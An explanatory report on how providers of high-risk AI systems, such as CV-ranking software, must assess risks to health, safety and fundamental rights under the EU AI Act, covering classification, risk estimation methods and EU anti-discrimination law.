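# How providers of high-risk AI systems assess effects on health, safety and fundamental rights

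## Who must assess a high-risk system, and when the duty applies

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, imposes few requirements on most AI software, and sets its heaviest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. A company that supplies a high-risk system must examine how it may affect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, before the first sale and for as long as customers use it. These fundamental rights are those in the EU Charter, including equal treatment, privacy, dignity and fair working conditions.

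Software that ranks CVs is a typical case. An employer uploads a vacancy and the applications, and the software scores each applicant and produces a shortlist. The company that sells the software is the provider. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, for money or free of charge. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. An employer that builds a ranking tool for itself is both. A provider outside the EU has the same duties if it sells the system in the EU or if someone uses the system's output there.

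The Act ties most of the provider's duties to the system's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A sales page that promises to find the best candidates therefore counts along with the manual. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If a recruitment system marks down every CV with a two-year gap, each applicant who loses an interview suffers a moderate harm, but this happens at every employer that buys the system. Software that sets the pace of a packing line may injure few people but injure them badly. The definition provides no common scale for comparing a lost interview with a damaged back, so the provider has to find a way to compare them in the risk management that Article 9 requires. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus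 on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of all these definitions.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. The second depends on the system's use. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas, from border control to credit scoring. The CV ranker is high-risk in this second way, under point 4 of the list, which covers employment.

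In workplaces, product law matters mainly for machinery, such as AI that halts a robot arm when a person steps too close. A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this coverage. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI serving only convenience, performance or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, although AI whose failure would endanger people still does. The amendment also moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section, and the duty to assess risks is not among them, so any such duty must come from machinery law. In workplaces, the AI Act's duty to assess risks therefore applies mainly to providers of systems covered by Annex III.

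The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed guide to which systems count as high-risk. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026 and appears not to have issued a final version by late November 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators and providers will probably rely on its examples.

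In the European Commission's view, having a human make the final hiring decision does not change a system's classification, because the system's purpose stays the same. The Commission also holds that the provider of a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, cannot avoid the high-risk classification just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. If the provider presents the product as suitable for almost any use, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Simply excluding hiring does not help a provider whose own examples show the product sorting applicants.

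### Workplace uses, and the exemption

Point 4 of Annex III has two parts. Part (a) covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. Part (b) covers the working relationship after that:

- decisions that affect its terms, and decisions on promotion or termination;
- the allocation of tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits;
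- the monitoring and evaluation of performance and behaviour.

Freelancers and platform workers come under both parts, whatever their contracts call them.

In the European Commission's draft, point 4 does not cover software that sends the nearest courier or gives a forklift job to someone with a forklift permit, because distance and permits are objective facts separate from the worker's personality and conduct. It does cover software that withholds delivery slots from couriers who accept fewer jobs, and shift schedulers that rank shop workers by punctuality and by how often they decline shifts, since lower-ranked workers may get fewer and less predictable hours. Monitoring workers is high-risk even where it has no effect on pay or hours, but the Commission would exclude systems that employers use purely for medical or safety reasons and systems that give feedback only to the worker. The safety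 exclusion is a little awkward in a law about health and safety, because a badly designed fatigue detector can also hurt people. If the detector is not a safety component of a regulated product either, its provider may owe no assessment under the Act.

A system on the list can still escape. Article 6(3) exempts it if it meets any one of four conditions, which the draft illustrates with examples from personnel work:

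- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register.
- It improves the result of a finished human activity, for instance by tidying the language of promotion reports after managers have settled the ratings.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An audit of old hiring decisions on anonymised data would qualify.
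- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment, such as compiling attendance records into a monthly report.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly, but it treats meeting any one of them as enough. The provider does not have to show separately that the system poses no significant risk, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain.

None of the four conditions exempts a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance, reliability or ability to do a task. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for departures from a firm's usual hiring pattern and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters who ran the interviews. The software might have met the third condition, but it stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

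The CV ranker is not exempt, for two reasons. It evaluates applicants' fitness for a job from their personal data, which is profiling on any ordinary reading, and its scores are a main input to the decision. The Commission lists such a tool as high-risk even where recruiters remain free to override it. Software that recognises the information in CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search is exempt. (The draft describes this as a narrow procedural task but cites the point on preparatory tasks, an error that a final version may correct.) A job-description generator is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the software only writes them up. If the software also decides which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk, because those requirements shape who gets hired. A provider cannot split a ranker into harmless-looking modules and exempt them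 one by one, because the Commission would assess the combined system. The same applies to chains of AI agents that together serve a high-risk purpose.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. A provider that relies on it must write down its reasons before sale, including why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database, where prospective buyers can look it up. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can later reclassify the system and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

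### What the provider owes, and what the employer owes

High-risk status brings a set of duties for the provider. The ones that bear on effects on people are these.

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Identify, estimate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Check that training, validation and test data suit the purpose, and look for bias in them |
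| 13 | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 15 | Reach and declare a suitable level of accuracy, and make the system robust and secure |
| 17 | Run a quality management system with written procedures for all of this |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |
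| 73 | Report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights |

Article 4a, added in the 2026 amendment, allows providers, under strict conditions, to look for bias using specially protected data such as ethnic origin or health. Providers must also complete a conformity assessment before sale, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements.

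Employers have lighter duties than providers. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system in the workplace. Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the deployer carries out. The deployer bases it on the actual setting, whereas the provider has to imagine the workplaces from the system's intended purpose. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, which groups of people the use may affect, what harm they may suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if things go wrong.

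Few private employers will have to carry out this assessment. Article 27, as adopted in 2024, covers public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of systems that judge people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV ranker must carry out the assessment, and a private company that runs a hospital as a public service very likely must too, but a supermarket chain need not. A bank must assess its credit scoring, but on the natural reading Article 27 does not require it to assess the software that ranks its job applicants.

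The exact scope of the duty is still under discussion. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for the assessment and a notice on which deployers the duty covers. The Commission may use the notice to define what counts as a public service, but it is unlikely to be able to extend the duty to the supermarket, because its guidance cannot widen the law.

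For most private employers, the provider's assessment is the only one of its kind that the AI Act requires. Other laws partly fill the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an impact assessment where the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people, as it is in much automated hiring and monitoring, and workplace safety law requires employers to assess dangers to their staff. Neither assessment covers exactly the same risks. If the provider of the ranker never considered how it treats applicants with foreign diplomas, the AI Act does not require the supermarket to do so.

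### When an employer becomes the provider

An employer can unintentionally take on all of the provider's duties. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on these duties in three situations.

A company can take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system that someone else built. The simplest way is to put its own name on the system, as when a staffing agency brands another company's high-risk tool for ranking job applicants, though contracts may divide the work differently between the two companies. Another way is to make a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. An employer that retrains the tool on its own past hires could well be making such a modification, unless the provider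 foresaw that retraining and assessed it.

The last case, a system that becomes high-risk only when someone changes its purpose, is likely to surprise the most people. A personnel department that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score job applications becomes the provider of a recruitment system and must meet all of a provider's duties, including risk management and data checks. It will usually know very little about how the chatbot's developer trained the underlying model. Article 25 obliges the original provider to cooperate and share information, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so an employer that ignored a clear exclusion gets the least help. Where the exclusion was vague, the European Commission's view of general-purpose systems suggests that the chatbot's original provider is responsible. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which need to cover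 this case.

### The dates, and the dispute over the delay

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, no authority can demand a workplace AI provider's assessment under the Act. Evidence about practice so far comes from companies' preparations, researchers' audits and comparable laws elsewhere.

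The Act applies to a system first sold before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Orrick describes the systems covered as "substantially modified", a term the Act defines, while the European Commission refers to "significant changes in their designs", which the Act does not define. It is therefore unclear whether replacing the language model but keeping the same screens counts as a significant change. This matters because providers of hiring software often make changes like that. The Act also defines placing on the market as the first supply of a system, so an unchanged ranker released in 2027 could apparently still be sold to new customers in 2029 without any of the duties in the table.

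The main argument for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. These are European technical standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. Several countries were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Without standards, each provider would have had to decide for itself what counts as a sufficient test for bias or a tolerable risk, and might have had to redo the work once the standards came out. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported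 that banks were relieved by the delay.

In November 2025 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including trade unions, opposed the wider package of changes to EU digital law that contained the delay, describing the package as a retreat from protections people had already won. Their case is strongest on timing. Employers already use AI to rank applicants and monitor staff, and the delay lets providers sell such systems for sixteen more months without examining how they affect those people. The rule for existing systems makes this worse because it rewards providers for releasing a product before December 2027 and then leaving its design unchanged.

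The argument from standards is fair but limited. Standards are voluntary, and the requirements themselves have been public since 2024, so a provider could have begun its risk assessment at any point since then. The new date also applies whether or not the standards are ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

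## How risks are identified, estimated and accepted

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, a routine that it must document and repeat throughout the AI system's life. The provider looks for ways the AI system could harm people, estimates how likely and serious each harm is, takes measures against it, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current wording, which the 2026 amendment appears to have left unchanged. The article has ten short paragraphs and prescribes no method of calculation.

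Guidance on the method is unfinished. The European Commission promised further guidelines on the high-risk requirements in its draft on classification, and included them in its list of work for 2026, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It appears not to have published them by early December 2026. The European standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC, circulated a draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, in May 2026 and warned that it may change without notice. Germany took public comments on it until 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the page for the draft from DIN, the German standards institute. The *AI Risk Management* page of the online shop iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Anyone can read the contents list and most of the definitions for free, but the requirements are in the paid version.

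### Finding the risks

The provider starts with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when customers use the system for its intended purpose. The draft standard describes these risks as a chain of hazard, hazardous situation and harm, an approach it takes from product safety. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to the hazard, and harm is injury to health or interference with a fundamental right. The draft also uses the term "risk scenario", and part of an annex covers how the four terms relate.

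Suppose the CV ranker converts each uploaded file to plain text before scoring it, and the parser that does this reads straight across the page. It scrambles two-column CVs and loses the jobs listed in them. This fault is the hazard. The hazardous situation arises when someone sends a two-column CV to an employer that uses the software, and the harm occurs when the ranker finds no work experience and drops a qualified applicant. The provider can intervene at any of these stages by repairing the parser, asking applicants for a different format, or stopping the ranker from scoring a CV that it could not read.

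The committee that wrote the draft adapted its definition of harm from an international guide on safety standards. In the version that iTeh Standards reproduces, the committee added interference with fundamental rights and counted damage to property only where it can lead to injury or such interference. Interference means any impairment of the protection that a right gives, even if the person loses nothing by it or does not know about it. A job applicant who never learns why an employer rejected them may therefore still have suffered harm.

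The provider still has to work out which right is at stake. The fault affects the right to data protection, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and the parser has produced a false work history. It may also affect equal treatment if two-column CVs are more common among applicants of one ethnic origin. A missed interview is not enough on its own to show that a right is affected, because nobody has a fundamental right to a job interview and employers may reject good applicants for poor reasons.

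Article 9 also requires the provider to estimate risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the draft standard, misuse can be unintentional, and the provider has to consider the behaviour of every relevant type of user. For example, a recruiter might read only the twenty highest-ranked CVs, although the instructions present the score as one input among several. The article is loosely worded on whether providers must also address the risks from misuse. It calls for measures against the risks identified under the intended purpose, which literally leaves out misuse. But a later paragraph requires providers to reduce the risks they identify and evaluate in the whole process, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the narrower wording.

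Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through the system's design and development, or through adequate technical information. If a retailer closes half of its personnel department because the ranker saves time, the provider probably does not have to manage the effect on those staff. The limit is vague, since a sentence in the manual can slightly reduce a great many risks. Taken literally, it would also exclude any risk that no design or information could reduce, however serious. A more sensible reading is that a risk stays in the assessment if the provider can do something about it, and that whatever remains afterwards counts as residual risk.

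The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. A CV ranker could affect minors if employers use it to fill apprenticeships or holiday jobs. The draft standard defines vulnerable groups broadly, including people who depend on the system's decisions for their livelihood, people with little access to redress, and people whose difficulty is temporary, such as those who have just lost a job or moved to another country. This definition could cover most job applicants and nearly every courier who gets work through an app. The provider therefore still has to work out which applicants are worse placed than the rest, so that it can examine the effects on them most closely.

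### Estimating how likely a harm is

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that "probability", "severity" and "combination" in the Act's definition of risk each have several possible meanings, and that the choice among them can change the result.

A probability depends on which event one counts. For example, a forecast of a 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past. It may also mean that the forecaster expects rain for about 40% of the day, in which case it will almost certainly rain at some point.

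The parsing fault has the same ambiguity. Suppose that 20,000 people a year each apply once through the software, and the fault wrongly drops 0.5% of them. The harm is rare for a single application, at one in 200, but over a year it affects about 100 people and is practically certain to affect someone. The 0.5% is also an average across applicants whose risks differ, because the fault depends on the layout of the CV. Someone with a two-column CV may lose every application to every employer that uses the software, while applicants with ordinary CVs run no risk from the fault.

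In practice, the provider has to estimate the rate from tests. Suppose it tests the system on 300 CVs and finds no fault. The true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 200 wrongly dropped applicants a year. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 results without a fault is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. A common shortcut is that after n tests without a fault, the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n. If the true rate is 0.5%, a test of 300 CVs has about a 22% chance of missing the fault altogether.

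This holds only if the test CVs resemble the real ones. If the provider tests only single-column CVs, it learns nothing about the fault, however many pass.

Gasiola and colleagues describe several ways to treat a harm that has not yet occurred in the data. A frequentist, who equates probability with observed frequency, may put its probability at zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible, and updates it with the test results, so the estimate never reaches zero. An assessor can also use a confidence bound, choosing the upper one to be cautious or the lower one to be lenient. The table applies three of these methods to the parser and shows how many of 20,000 applicants a year the provider would expect the fault to drop. The Bayesian column uses a prior in which all rates are equally likely.

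| CVs tested without a fault | Observed rate | Bayesian estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 625 | 1,900 |
| 300 | 0 | 66 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 7 | 20 |

When tests find no faults, the observed fault rate is zero however few tests the provider runs. A provider that treats this as zero probability therefore has a reason to collect less data. This is one form of what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", which means choosing the interpretation that makes a system look least risky. Using the upper bound on the probability instead encourages the provider to collect more data, because every test without a fault lowers the estimate.

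They recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, since no single interpretation suits every case. That would make the uncertainty visible, but the provider would still have to choose one figure to act on. For harm to applicants, the upper bound seems the fairest default, because the provider, unlike the applicants, can reduce the uncertainty by testing more.

### Severity, and how to combine it with probability

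Severity is harder to measure. A loss of privacy may leave no visible trace and can matter more to one person than to another, and some effects spread too far to follow. Harms also have no common unit. Damage to property can be measured in money, but the Commission stated in its impact assessment for the AI Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Courts sometimes award money for such harms. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a person €400 for unlawfully sending their data outside the EU. But such an award compensates one person for one event, and it gives a provider little help in comparing a data leak with a lost interview.

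They suggest ranking harms instead, either in order or on a coarse scale from low to very high, so that an assessor doesn't have to claim that one harm is three times as bad as another. The draft standard allows this because its definition of severity does not require a number. How to rank interferences with particular rights, such as privacy and dignity, is a separate subject.

The simplest way to combine severity with probability is to multiply them:

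Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible harmful event, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. The sum runs over all such events. The result is an average of severity weighted by probability. Calculating it requires a numerical scale of severity, not just a ranking.

The Act does not settle which severity ratings are right, so the provider's choice of ratings can decide which risk ranks highest. For example, a provider of software that both screens job applicants and sets the pace of a packing line might give a lost interview a severity of 1 and a disabling injury a severity of 1,000. A hundred lost interviews a year would then add 100 to the sum, and a 5% yearly chance of one disabling injury would add 50, so the lost interviews would rank higher. If the provider rated the injury at 10,000 instead, the injury risk would add 500 and rank first.

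A catastrophic harm can also pass as a minor risk when expected risk is used, because multiplying its severity by a very small probability can give a small product. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot and favour a severity-first approach. The assessor judges severity, sets a threshold, and estimates probability only for harms above it. A probability-first approach reverses the order and can select different systems for attention.

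In their view, the Act puts severity before probability. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places because this interferes so gravely with people's rights. The ban does not depend on how probable the harm is. Annex III likewise lists uses that can do serious harm, and a low probability of harm matters only afterwards, when a provider claims an exemption under Article 6(3). They add that assessors should weigh the expected risk against the benefits of the system's purpose and the burden of regulating it.

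This is a convincing account of how the legislature sorted AI systems into classes. It fits Article 9 less well, because that article applies to systems already classed as high-risk and requires the provider to estimate the individual risks within each one. A severity threshold could exclude the parsing fault from that estimate entirely. Losing one interview is a moderate harm, so a provider that sets the threshold above moderate would never count the 100 people who lose one each year. To avoid this, the provider has to consider the number of people affected when it judges severity, or estimate probability for moderate harms as well.

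### Whether rights can be weighed at all

Some legal scholars object to putting a value on a fundamental right, which they regard as a contradiction. Gasiola and colleagues attribute to Yeung and Bygrave the view that rights are moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. Once a right has a number, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. A ranker that screened out disabled applicants might then be judged acceptable if it saved employers enough time. The word "acceptable" in Article 9 adds to the worry, because it suggests that some interference with rights is tolerable.

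Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already compare interferences with rights by degree. To decide whether a limit on a right is proportionate, a court has to judge how serious the interference is, and it can do so without putting a monetary value on the right. They add that the Act needs some way to decide which systems deserve strict rules, unless it regulates all of them alike. They also argue that a severity-first approach preserves the boundary the critics care about, because the harm of interfering with the recognised core of a right outweighs the system's purpose whatever the benefits. They accept, however, that a very low probability of that harm may justify strict requirements instead of a ban.

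The reply shows that rights can be ranked and compared, but not that the provider should do it. A court hears both sides and publishes its reasons, whereas a provider weighs the rights of strangers against the prospects of its own product. Gasiola and colleagues accept much of this point, since they warn that risk hacking becomes possible when providers choose the method themselves.

A provider cannot simply adopt the legislature's reasoning about costs, because Article 9 requires it to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. That is a stricter test than whether the benefit exceeds the expense. Other phrases in the article, such as "reasonably mitigated" and "appropriate balance", leave some room for considering cost, but it is unclear how much.

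The draft standard separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. It also identifies rights that private organisations have a particular legal duty to protect, for example under data protection or anti-discrimination law. One of its annexes covers differences in how the law protects fundamental rights and how to set criteria for accepting interferences with them. An acceptable rate of interference is hard to reconcile with an absolute right. Even for a qualified right, a provider cannot make an unlawful practice lawful by listing it as a residual risk.

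### Choosing measures and accepting the rest

An estimate made before the first sale is partly guesswork, so Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate risks that come to light in post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing collection and review of data on the system in use. For example, the provider of the ranker might learn that two-column CVs are standard in a country where it has just found its first customers. It would then have to estimate the risk again and might need new measures.

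Under Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it then adds controls where appropriate, such as an alarm or a human check. It also gives deployers information and, if they need it, training. The draft standard also has a clause on a hierarchy of risk control. Such an order is practical because a repaired parser works for every applicant, while a warning about two-column CVs works only if a recruiter reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it. Providers must take account of what they can expect deployers to know, so a ranker for small shops needs simpler safeguards than one for specialist staffing agencies.

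Measures can also interfere with each other. If the provider collects data on applicants' ethnic origin to look for bias, it creates a new privacy risk. If it sends more CVs to recruiters for checking, they give each CV less attention. Article 9 therefore requires the provider to consider how the measures for all the high-risk requirements work in combination.

The provider has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. If a ranker has ten separate faults and each wrongly drops 20 of the 20,000 applicants a year, each fault may look tolerable, but together they could deny 200 people a year a fair chance at a job.

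The article requires that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. At first, this has to be the provider. The CEN-CENELEC draft would require the provider to establish objective criteria for acceptability, but it specifies no acceptable levels. Its contents list includes separate processes for setting the criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk, and an annex on the evidence behind them. The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. It also recommends consultation to bring different views into the criteria. A provider that cannot reach the affected people could consult groups that represent them, such as charities or advocacy organisations. For workplace software, trade unions would be a natural choice, although the draft does not name them.

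There is a good argument for leaving the level open, since the same standard has to serve CV rankers, credit scoring and border control, and no single number could suit them all. But one provider could then tolerate five wrongly dropped applicants a year and a competitor 500, and both could claim to have objective criteria. The competitor might struggle to defend its figure, and an authority could reject it, but no authority will have to decide such a case under the Act before December 2027.

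### Testing, and a decision on the parsing fault

Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it, and earlier in development where appropriate. The tests help to identify suitable risk management measures and must show that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. Providers may also test in real-world conditions, under separate rules, but don't have to. They must choose their metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. Otherwise they could set the thresholds to fit the results. Under the draft standard, the test plan goes into the risk management file, which holds the records from the whole process, so a reviewer can compare the plan with the results.

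For the ranker, the provider could require that parsing errors cause at most 0.1% of applicants, or 20 people a year, to be wrongly dropped, and that the 95% upper bound on this rate be below 0.1%. The original parser, with its rate of 0.5%, is very likely to fail any reasonably large test.

The provider first changes the design. It replaces the parser with one that recognises columns and adds a check that withholds the score when dates or jobs seem to be missing from the text. A recruiter then has to read the CV. Busy recruiters may well ignore unscored CVs, which is foreseeable misuse, so the software does not let them complete a shortlist until someone has opened each one. The instructions explain why these CVs have no score and warn recruiters not to treat them as weak applications.

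Next, the provider tests the new version on 10,000 CVs whose contents it already knows. Up to four wrongful rejections in a sample of that size would meet the threshold, and the provider finds three. That is a rate of 0.03%, or six people a year, with an upper bound of about 0.08%, or 16 people a year.

Although the system meets the threshold, Article 9 separately requires the provider to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible. Suppose all three errors involved scanned CVs from which the parser lost a page and the check failed to detect the loss. The software could show applicants the work history it extracted and let them correct it. This is clearly feasible and would probably catch most of the remaining errors, so the provider should add it and test again.

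The correction screen does not help applicants who email a CV that the employer then uploads. For them, the provider could tell recruiters to read scanned CVs in full. The provider would then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it decides that a handful of errors a year is acceptable, it should record the estimate, the upper bound, the measures it considered and its reasons. It should also plan how to detect an error in the estimate. Reading a random sample of rejected CVs would be slow, because at a rate of 0.03% a reviewer would have to read roughly 3,000 to find one error. Running a second parser over the rejected CVs and checking where its output differs from the first parser's would find errors much faster.

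The error rate may still differ between groups. If a tenth of the applicants are over 55 and all the errors with scanned CVs affect them, their error rate is 0.3%, ten times the overall rate. Whether the provider may accept that difference depends on discrimination law as well as its own threshold.

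## When unequal treatment is unlawful discrimination

The AI Act does not define discrimination. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union law", which leaves the definition to older equality legislation. Lawmakers wrote that legislation mainly with employers in mind, and judges developed it in disputes over pensions, pay and dismissal. The older legislation already applies to employers that use AI, regardless of when the Act's obligations take effect.

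Three EU directives matter most at work. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) covers racial or ethnic origin, *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) covers sex. All three apply to selection criteria, promotion, training, working conditions, dismissal and pay, and they protect people seeking self-employed work as well as employees. The two directives from 2000 do not cover differences in treatment based on nationality, although other EU law protects workers from other member states. Directives take effect through national laws, which may protect people further, so a provider that sells in several countries has to treat the directives as a minimum.

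The EU Charter also bans discrimination, and it names more grounds than the directives do, including language, social origin and political opinion. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) treats the list of grounds as complete, although the words "such as" before it suggest that it is open. Lawyers disagree about how far the Charter binds private companies directly. The directives are therefore a firmer starting point for a provider of hiring software.

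### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. An employer that refuses to hire women discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. For example, requiring all staff to be at least 180 cm tall indirectly discriminates against women, unless the job really needs tall people. Neither form requires intent, so nobody has to show that a software developer wanted the result.

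An employer can defend indirect discrimination by justifying the rule, but it can defend direct discrimination only under a specific exception. National law may allow a difference in treatment where a characteristic is a genuine and determining requirement of the job, such as an actor's sex for some roles. It may also allow positive action for disadvantaged groups. The exception for age is broader, because countries may permit direct differences in treatment that pursue a legitimate aim, such as an employment policy goal, by appropriate and necessary means.

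Disabled people also have a right to reasonable accommodation. The employer must take the measures that a particular person needs to apply for a job, do it or advance in it, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Whether it is disproportionate depends on the cost, the size of the employer and any public funding the employer could get. Suppose a timed online test gives every applicant twenty minutes, and an applicant with a motor impairment needs thirty. The employer must allow the extra time, but can do so only if the software has a setting for it. A provider should therefore look for such obstacles one by one, because an average score for disabled applicants would not reveal them.

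In September 2025 the Court of Justice extended this protection to some carers. In *Bervidi*, a metro station worker in Italy asked for a permanent post with fixed morning hours so she could care for her severely disabled son. The Court held that the ban on indirect discrimination also protects a worker disadvantaged by caring for a disabled child, and that the employer must consider reasonable accommodation. Shift-scheduling software that lets managers record only a worker's own disability would miss such cases.

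### Who is compared, and what counts as a disadvantage

For direct discrimination, the two people must be in comparable but not necessarily identical situations, and the second person can be hypothetical. This comparison is unusually easy to set up with software, because a tester can submit the same application twice and change only the applicant's sex.

Courts assess claims of indirect discrimination by comparing groups, and the choice of groups can decide the result. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court of Justice told the British judges to compare the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet it. It would be evidence of discrimination if a considerably smaller percentage of women than men met the condition, or if a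 smaller gap stayed much the same over a long period. The Court said the 1985 figures did not appear to show a considerable difference. The House of Lords later found the gap persistent enough to require justification, but accepted the one the government gave.

The Court took a different statistical approach in 2024, in a case about overtime pay at KfH, a German dialysis provider. The overtime rule disadvantaged part-time staff, about 85% of whom were women. Women also made up 68% of the full-time staff. The Court held that a large majority of women among the disadvantaged workers could be enough, even if most of the other workers were also women. A provider that calculates only one of these comparisons may therefore leave out the one a court prefers.

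The disadvantage does not have to be serious or obvious. The Court held this in *CHEZ* (2015), where a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a district where most residents were Roma, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It interpreted "particular disadvantage" to mean that the rule particularly disadvantages people of a certain ethnic origin. Statistics are one way to show this, and the directives leave the rules of evidence largely to national law. The directives also refer to a rule that *would* disadvantage a group, so a provider can assess the disadvantage before any applicant has suffered it.

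The scanned CVs from the previous section are a hard case. All three applicants wrongly rejected in the provider's test were over 55, an age group that made up a tenth of the sample. If age made no difference, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand, though a coincidence becomes more likely if the provider compared many groups. The gap is tiny in absolute terms, since 99.7% of the older applicants were not wrongly rejected. A court that followed *Seymour-Smith* might therefore not find it considerable, but one that followed *CHEZ* might ask only whether the fault particularly affects older people. The provider has good reason to fix the fault either way, because an extraction error serves no aim that could justify the difference.

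The law has a gap where a disadvantage arises from a combination of grounds, such as age and sex. For example, a ranker might shortlist 26% of younger women, 20% of younger men, 26% of older men and 14% of older women, from groups of equal size. Women overall would do three points worse than men, and older applicants three points worse than younger ones, but older women would be shortlisted at just over half the rate of older men. *Parris* (2016) makes such a pattern difficult to challenge. David Parris could not get a survivor's pension for his male partner because the scheme required couples to have married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60, and Irish law had not allowed him to do so by then. The Court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and held that the two together could not create discrimination that neither created alone.

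Meding considers it unclear whether and how the Court recognises intersectional discrimination, which is based on a combination of grounds. EU legislators have since recognised it for pay: the Pay Transparency Directive, which countries had to put into national law by 7 June 2026, covers discrimination based on sex combined with other grounds. For hiring, *Parris* is still an obstacle to recognising it. A provider should still test combinations of grounds, because the older women in the example lose their chance of a job even if a court would not find discrimination.

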